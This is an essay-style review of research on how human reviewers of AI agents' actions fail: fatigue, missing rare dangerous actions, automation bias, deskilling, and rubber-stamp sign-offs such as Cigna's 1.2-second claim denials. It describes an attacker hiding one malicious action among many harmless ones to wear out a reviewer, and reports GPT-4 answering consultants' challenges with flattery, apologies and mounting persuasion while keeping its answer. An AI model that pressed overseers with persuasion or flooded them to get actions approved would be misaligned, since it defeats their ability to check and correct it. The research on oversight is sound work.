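A reviewer who stops reading a permission prompt early saves time but sees less of the evidence, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Quotas like the ones content moderators worked under pressure reviewers to decide quickly.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, in pictures of up to 18 objects. They could look for as long as they liked and took less than three seconds on average. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people had been answering 231 milliseconds faster just before they missed one than just before they found one. Participants chose their own pace, so this doesn't prove that speed caused the misses.

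In many of the misses, participants noticed the tool just after answering "no" out of habit. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. This group missed 27% of the rare tools at first but only 10% after corrections, while participants without the key missed 31%. Approving a long run of harmless commands could create the same habit, and an approved command usually starts running at once, so the reviewer may not have time to correct a mistake.

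Making people slow down doesn't necessarily help. People still missed many rare targets when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues penalised them for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that these people may simply have waited before starting to search. Extra time is useful only if the reviewer spends it getting more information, such as by opening the script that a command will run.

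### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the British Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948 and recommended half-hour shifts. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that later researchers saw the decline, now called the vigilance decrement, within five minutes on some demanding tasks.

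Researchers still disagree about why attention declines during long periods of watching, after more than 75 years of study, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research*. One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. Another is that it is too dull, so the mind wanders. There is evidence for both. Attention can fall faster when a task gets harder, and making a dull task more varied can improve attention. Other researchers think people keep the same mental capacity but gradually lose control over where it goes, or decide that something else would be a better use of it. People may also see the signals as well as before but demand more evidence before reporting one.

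Reviewing an agent's actions could tire people by being difficult, as with an unfamiliar shell command, or boring, as with the fortieth request to run the same tests.

Experienced people doing real work don't always get worse, however. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not decline significantly as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms.

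Even this study can't rule out a modest decline. Its margin of error for the change in the odds of detecting a cancer across 200 women runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small decline in detection. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, the rate of detected cancers fell by 5% and the rate of false alarms by 19%.

The experts had several advantages over Mackworth's volunteers. They could look at a mammogram until they reached a decision, whereas a double jump of the clock hand was over in an instant. They also chose their own pace and breaks, and they had a strong reason to care about the result. Pace seems to matter in baggage screening too. In a study of 22 screeners at an international airport, detection clearly declined over time only when the bags came quickly.

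Testers in Anthropic's coding study caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in long sessions, even though they could answer each permission prompt at their own pace, as radiologists can when reading mammograms.

### Why people miss rare targets

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

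The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell targets from other items and their decision threshold, which is how much evidence they require before calling something a target.

To see how a threshold can produce the effect, suppose a reviewer gives each action a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for harmless actions and 3 for dangerous ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who stops everything above 1.5 misses 6.7% of the dangerous actions and stops 6.7% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2.5 means missing 31% of the dangerous actions but stopping only 0.6% of the harmless ones. The reviewer tells the two kinds of action apart equally well in both cases. These numbers are invented to resemble the 2005 result.

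The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 9 |

Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore raise the threshold when danger is rare. In this example, raising it is wrong only if missing a dangerous action is more than about 25 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Missing the deletion of a live database could easily be that bad. Even then, a reviewer whose accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, as moderators' scores did, has a reason to raise the threshold.

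Haste alone can't explain the effect. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) highlights an experiment in which targets appeared in 98% of simulated bags. People raised more false alarms, as expected if they had lowered their threshold for answering "yes", but they did not answer "yes" any faster.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably change. The true shift may be smaller than the published average, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which is a common sign of publication bias. Most of the experiments used base rates of 2% to 5%. Dangerous actions by an agent may be far rarer, and there is little evidence about targets that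 rare.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Users of agents get a rough version of this feedback, since they usually see that nothing breaks after they approve a command. It can mislead them when the damage shows up later, as with a leaked password. When targets became rarer in some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened their idea of what counts as a target. A reviewer who never learns what happened after an approval might therefore become more suspicious over time, especially if "risky" is vaguely defined.

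*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges the threshold explanation. In the experiment, 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind-wandering explained most of the increase in misses when Ts were rare.

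The result needs replication with rarer targets and harder searches. It also relies on people's own reports, and the researchers think rarity probably has some direct effect as well. But if they are right about mind-wandering, a reviewer whose attention has drifted may miss a dangerous command that they would have refused had they considered the evidence.

### Do trained screeners and radiologists miss rare targets too?

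Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the banned objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

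Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) provide the best evidence from clinical work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary queue of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its daily work.

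The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no other patients to deal with. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder for real patients, but a busy clinic also has more distractions. They could not avoid these differences, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

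An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that rarity made no difference to radiologists' accuracy. This conflicts less than it seems to, because the study measured how well radiologists could tell diseased images from healthy ones across all thresholds for calling an image diseased, which would not show a shift in the threshold they used. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed in a way consistent with such a shift.

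Some kinds of dangerous action are much rarer than others, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent might watch for file deletions, which are fairly common, but overlook a command that changes who can read a storage folder.

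### A model of limited capacity

If people tire of reviewing, asking them about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

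*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews already done and *r* is the chance of catching the next dangerous action. If *C* is 25, that chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews. It falls to 50% after 50 reviews and to 20% after 65, where it stays.

Turan combined this reviewer with an automated guard that gave each of 125 actions a risk score. Actions above a cut-off went to the reviewer and the rest ran automatically. If the cut-off is too high, dangerous actions run without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer has to check so many actions that they are worn out by the time many of the dangerous ones arrive.

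| Capacity (*C*) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best cut-off | Dangerous actions let through at that cut-off | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says so. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do. The three "reviewers" who agreed only moderately about which of these actions were risky were characters played by a language model.

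Turan also chose the 125 actions to be hard. They include disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming, and Turan labelled 83 of them as needing a person's approval or as ones to block. Dangerous actions are presumably a tiny fraction of those in ordinary use. Here there are so many that even a perfect guard that sent only those 83 to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let more than a third of them through. The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones were evenly spaced, the formula gives about 51% let through under full review, compared with the 57% Turan reports.

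If the shape of the curve is right, though, each needless request makes the reviewer less likely to read a necessary one properly. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session and one of them, at a random point, is dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 56% chance of catching it. Removing 50 of the harmless requests raises that chance to 88%. An automated filter might remove the dangerous request by mistake, but the chance of catching it would stay above 56% unless the filter made that mistake more than about 36% of the time.

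The rarity effect strengthens the case for asking reviewers less often, because removing those 50 requests also doubles the share of requests that are dangerous. Turan's model omits this effect and starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer requests could prevent fatigue but would not help a reviewer who can't recognise the danger when fresh.

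An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, though a patient attacker could eventually wear out that reviewer as well.

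### Measuring a real reviewer's capacity

Turan proposes replacing the assumed curve with one measured in people. Such a study would have to place dangerous requests at random points in the session and record the catch rate at each. It would also have to follow the same people throughout, because an average curve can hide large differences between individuals. Varying the breaks would show whether they restore reliability, a possibility the formula leaves out.

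It would also have to record the false alarm rate, which is how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. If reviewers refuse fewer dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones as the session goes on, they have probably raised their threshold for refusing. If they refuse fewer dangerous requests but just as many harmless ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

An experiment should vary the number of requests separately from the share that are dangerous. Adding harmless requests both tires reviewers and makes dangerous requests rarer, so the two effects would otherwise be hard to distinguish. Participants should also have a task of their own to finish.

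The greatest difficulty is the number of prompts a study needs. To distinguish reliably between catch rates of 50% and 40%, it needs nearly 400 dangerous prompts in each group, or nearly 400,000 prompts per group if one in 1,000 is dangerous. Researchers could raise the share of dangerous prompts, but reviewers would then probably catch a higher percentage of them than they do at work. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by slowly adding their test cases to a queue that radiologists were already reading. A company with many agent users could add test prompts to their normal work in the same way.

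## Why do reviewers accept a machine's wrong proposal?

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may approve a bad action because a machine proposed it. This automation bias has several causes. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, and agreeing with it usually takes less work than checking it. They also become less suspicious of a machine that has been right many times, and they can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence.

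Fatigue makes reviewers worse as a session goes on, whether or not a machine advises them. Automation bias leads reviewers to make worse decisions with wrong advice than with no advice, and it can affect even the first item they review.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time about whether a file is safe to delete, a reviewer is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the AI is right 84% of the time. A reviewer who always deferred to the AI would make fewer mistakes than one who always followed their own judgment, but would never catch the AI's mistakes.

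### The first answer on the screen

Wrong advice seems to do more damage when people see it before they have made up their own minds, and a permission prompt always shows the agent's proposal first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants accused of various crimes. A supposed AI gave them advice either before or after they made their own judgment, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before.

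In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The work came with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, but some teachers received work that deserved 8 and others received work that deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks. Each teacher marked only one piece of work, so tiredness can't explain the result.

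When the work deserved 8 but the suggested mark was 5, teachers' marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points. When the work deserved 2, the label made no detectable difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases.

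The teachers also left large errors in marks they thought a colleague had given. Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment with doctors in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI. The same wrong advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Reviewers who seem to trust machines too much may partly be deferring to advice as they would if it came from a person.

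### Checking figures from emissions reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether effort, money and early impressions change how people check an AI's work. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as the company's 2020 emissions in one category. The worker could accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

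The experiment randomly varied whether workers had to type the right figure when they marked one as wrong, whether they could earn a bonus, and whether the figures for the first three tables were all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong figures.

Workers who had to type a correction objected less often than workers who only had to flag errors, so they accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall. Someone reviewing an agent's commands with the same reluctance could approve harmful ones.

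The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was worth £0.75, on top of the £1.95 task payment. Only the most accurate 10% received it, so many workers may have thought it was out of reach. Some errors were also too hard for workers to catch. Beck and colleagues report that workers caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

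Whether the first three figures were right or wrong had no meaningful effect either. This is some evidence against the idea that past reliability lowers suspicion, but three tables give a reviewer little experience of a system, and someone who has used a coding agent for months has seen it be right far more often. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

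Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Their suspicion improved their accuracy partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and it would help less if errors were rare.

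No group worked without the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

### Does expertise protect a reviewer?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists were asked to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

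*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of the brain's arteries. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The table shows how experience affected results in both studies.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
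| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both studies, very experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than less experienced readers. The AI's false aneurysm findings didn't change how many brain scans they rated as unremarkable, though each percentage in that study comes from only 30 readings. When the AI rated a mammogram wrongly, they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

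The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the 82.3%. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

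*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect. Wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, the feedback improved accuracy in both groups.

An AI can also mislead an expert by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without prompts.

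Expertise probably protects reviewers mainly by letting them form their own answer to compare with the machine's. This may be why the Greek teachers' experience made no detectable difference. The right and wrong answers were already marked, so the task needed little expertise.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to stop reviewers from accepting them. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

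### When people adjust a good estimate

People can also make a machine's output worse by changing it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students at ETH Zurich, to predict how US high school students ranked in a maths test. Each student's profile gave nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers picked cases where the two estimates differed by at most two percentiles.

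One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, and those were off by 17.4 percentiles on average. The other group could adjust the estimates and changed 63% of them, so its members were not rubber-stamping. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles. The difference is very small, but the adjustments were supposed to reduce the error.

Reviewers were slightly less likely to change the worst estimates than the better ones (60% compared with 64%), and when they did change the worst ones, they changed them by less. Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary for the University of Oxford's law blog, conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an emergency brake.

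But the participants had little chance of recognising the worst estimates. They saw only the nine facts that the model used, so they couldn't tell when a student had done far better than those facts suggested. They also never found out how accurate their predictions were. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers need information the machine lacks than that they defer too much. A coding agent's user often knows something the agent doesn't, such as what they meant by the request.

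The evidence for automation bias here is also weaker than the blog post suggests. In the published paper, people were as likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates as another person's, though they made somewhat smaller changes to the algorithm's. The blog post says they were less likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates.

### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can take away the practice its supervisor needs. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over often requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong, but the person no longer does the routine work that kept them in practice. The first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on years of running it by hand, but their successors may never have done so.

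The best recent evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that began using an AI to point out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, according to Sánchez. The Hospitalist reports that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

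The fall could have a cause other than lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after doctors started using the AI, so the doctors may have been rushed. They did only 648 of the later procedures without the AI. If they tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would have fallen even with no change in skill.

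The endoscopists may have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. It would be surprising if someone who had done two thousand colonoscopies forgot how to find an adenoma within three months. Bainbridge's concern about people who never learn the skill by hand would take years to test.

Programmers who hand most of their coding to agents could face the same problem. The wide gap between advanced programmers and beginners in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that reviewers could lose a lot of skill, or never gain it.

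### When the model argues back

A reviewer who doubts a proposal can ask the machine to explain it, but an explanation is not always evidence that the proposal is right. Many explanation tools produce an approximate account of a prediction after the AI has made it. Sánchez notes that different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may increase people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

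Chatbots give reasons even when nobody has asked to be convinced. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined five language models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of their conversations, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. Giving reasons is fine, but a reviewer still has to check whether a statistic the chatbot cites is true.

When a reviewer challenges a model, it may just respond with more arguments for its answer. For *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate answers from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of the consultants' prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

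*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from MIT's business school, describes how the AI's replies changed as consultants kept challenging it. The first replies added statistics to support the original recommendation. Later ones added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies contained a wider mix of arguments and claims to credibility. One reply apologised for "the confusion" and suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

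The consultants who challenged the model may have been more careful than most. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, which suggests that fewer than a third tried to validate the answers.

GPT-4 defended wrong answers as well as right ones, so the consultants could learn little from how strongly it defended an answer. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of how the model replied than of how often its replies persuaded anyone. A newer model might respond differently, but one that backed down whenever anyone objected would be no more useful as a check, because it would also abandon right answers.

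### When people and AI do better together

People also reject good advice from machines. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even though it outperformed humans. Sele and Chugunova found no such aversion. Their participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and more often when they could adjust its estimates.

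Doctors in one trial may have gained little from GPT-4 partly because they rejected good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they didn't test either explanation.

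Such results are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

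A likely reason is that the person has to decide when to overrule the AI. Someone who knows birds well can often tell when the AI has made a mistake, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews will overrule good advice about as readily as bad.

AI has helped experts in large medical trials where its suggestions were easy to check. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when an AI pointed out possible ones, compared with 40.4% without it. Neither trial tested the AI alone, so they don't show whether doctors using AI did better than the AI would have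 by itself.

Sánchez suggests that the AI helped in these trials because it pointed to a spot that the doctor could check by looking. Checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The idea is untested, but it would fit coding agents too. A programmer can quickly check whether a branch is shared, but judging a redesign of a whole program may take as long as doing the redesign.

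The results of Vaccaro and colleagues don't apply directly to approval gates, because in many of their experiments the person could replace the AI's answer with a worse one. At most gates a reviewer can only stop an action, so a poor reviewer may waste time but will seldom make the outcome more dangerous than if the agent had acted alone. The remote assistant in Austin could do more than stop an action, and sent a stopped car past a school bus.

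## When is a human signature only a formality?

A human signature is only a formality when the person signing has no realistic chance of changing the decision. Even alert, well-qualified reviewers who are suspicious of the machine can't provide a real check if they have no time to look, or if their employer values their signatures more than their objections, as when a manager wants the queue cleared.

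### Why an employer may not want a real check

Refusing an agent's action costs the employer money straight away, because the agent stops or a customer has to wait, but a wrong approval may cost it nothing for months, and the person harmed is often outside the organisation. The employer can easily count how many items each reviewer gets through. It learns how many harmful ones a reviewer missed only if it pays someone to check again, so a manager who relies on the available numbers will reward speed.

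A recorded approval can also help the employer satisfy a law that requires a human decision, and if something goes wrong, the employer can point to the person who signed.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who worked for nearly 15 years at Cigna, a large US health insurer. As a medical director, she was a doctor who decided whether the company should pay for treatment. Day found that nurses had prepared files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would have led Cigna to refuse the baby's epilepsy evaluation. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each case, so the time Day took to correct a file counted against her. Day said her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes, told her to work faster and put her on a performance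 improvement plan. This is one former employee's account, but it shows how catching errors can hurt a reviewer's record.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered it necessary. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

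At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, the doctors would have needed 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives said that the usual process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. Cigna would have lost money if each review had cost $200, so denying these claims made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost much less.

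Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and matches codes without using AI. Patients have already had the treatment, and their doctors can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before agreeing to a denial.

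If the figure is even roughly right, the doctors can't have considered each claim individually. The denials could still have been correct if Cigna's list of codes gave the right answer nearly every time, leaving the doctors little to add. But where the list was wrong, doctors working at that speed had almost no chance of noticing.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found it justified.

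One case can't show how often the denials were wrong, and the number of successful appeals wouldn't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. To measure the error rate, independent doctors would have to read the full records for a random sample of denials, including uncontested ones.

Customers sued Cigna in California in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the customers' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered the treatments. But the customers also alleged that the plans promised a decision by a medical director. The court, which had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, ruled that Cigna could not read such a promise as letting an algorithm decide "so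 long as a medical director pushes the button".

Two of the named customers were still in the case in August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that these customers ask the court on 29 October to let them represent other customers too, and that Cigna respond in January 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

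Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a publisher of reports on technology and human rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer. The system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and profile II gave access to the widest range, including training and subsidised jobs. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were assigned profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III. Officially, the clerks were to treat the system's output only as advice.

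Counting how often the clerks changed the computer's profile is an obvious way to check whether they were really deciding. Suppose they changed one profile in 100. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, they caught at most a tenth of the mistakes, but if only 1% were wrong, they may have caught them all. In general, the share of mistakes caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping only if the system is known to make many mistakes.

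Outsiders may have no way to know how many mistakes a system makes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, who analysed the Polish algorithm in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), note that restricted access makes it hard to tell whether such systems apply their statistical models correctly or use reliable data.

The override rate would also not measure any influence clerks had before the computer produced a profile. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 set answers, according to HIIG. A clerk who disagreed with the likely profile might have chosen a different answer and then would not have needed to change the profile.

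The government had a reason to discourage overrides. As *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* explains, critics of the previous system had complained that clerks had too much discretion, and supporters of the algorithm presented it as a way to standardise decisions across the country. Frequent overrides would have brought back the inconsistency the algorithm was meant to remove. A low override rate could therefore mean that the policy was working as intended, even if it treated some people badly.

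A challenge to the whole system ended the profiling, which a clerk reviewing one person's profile at a time could not have done. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the system violated data protection standards on procedural grounds, and the government withdrew it.

### Blame and legitimacy

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. That person may have had little control over what happened, but they were the last to touch the controls, so their mistake is the easiest to see. Passi and Singh apply the term to people who use agents.

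A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The assistant made a mistake, but Waymo designed the question, the display and the performance targets. If a company responds to such an error only by retraining or dismissing the person, the next assistant will face the same conditions.

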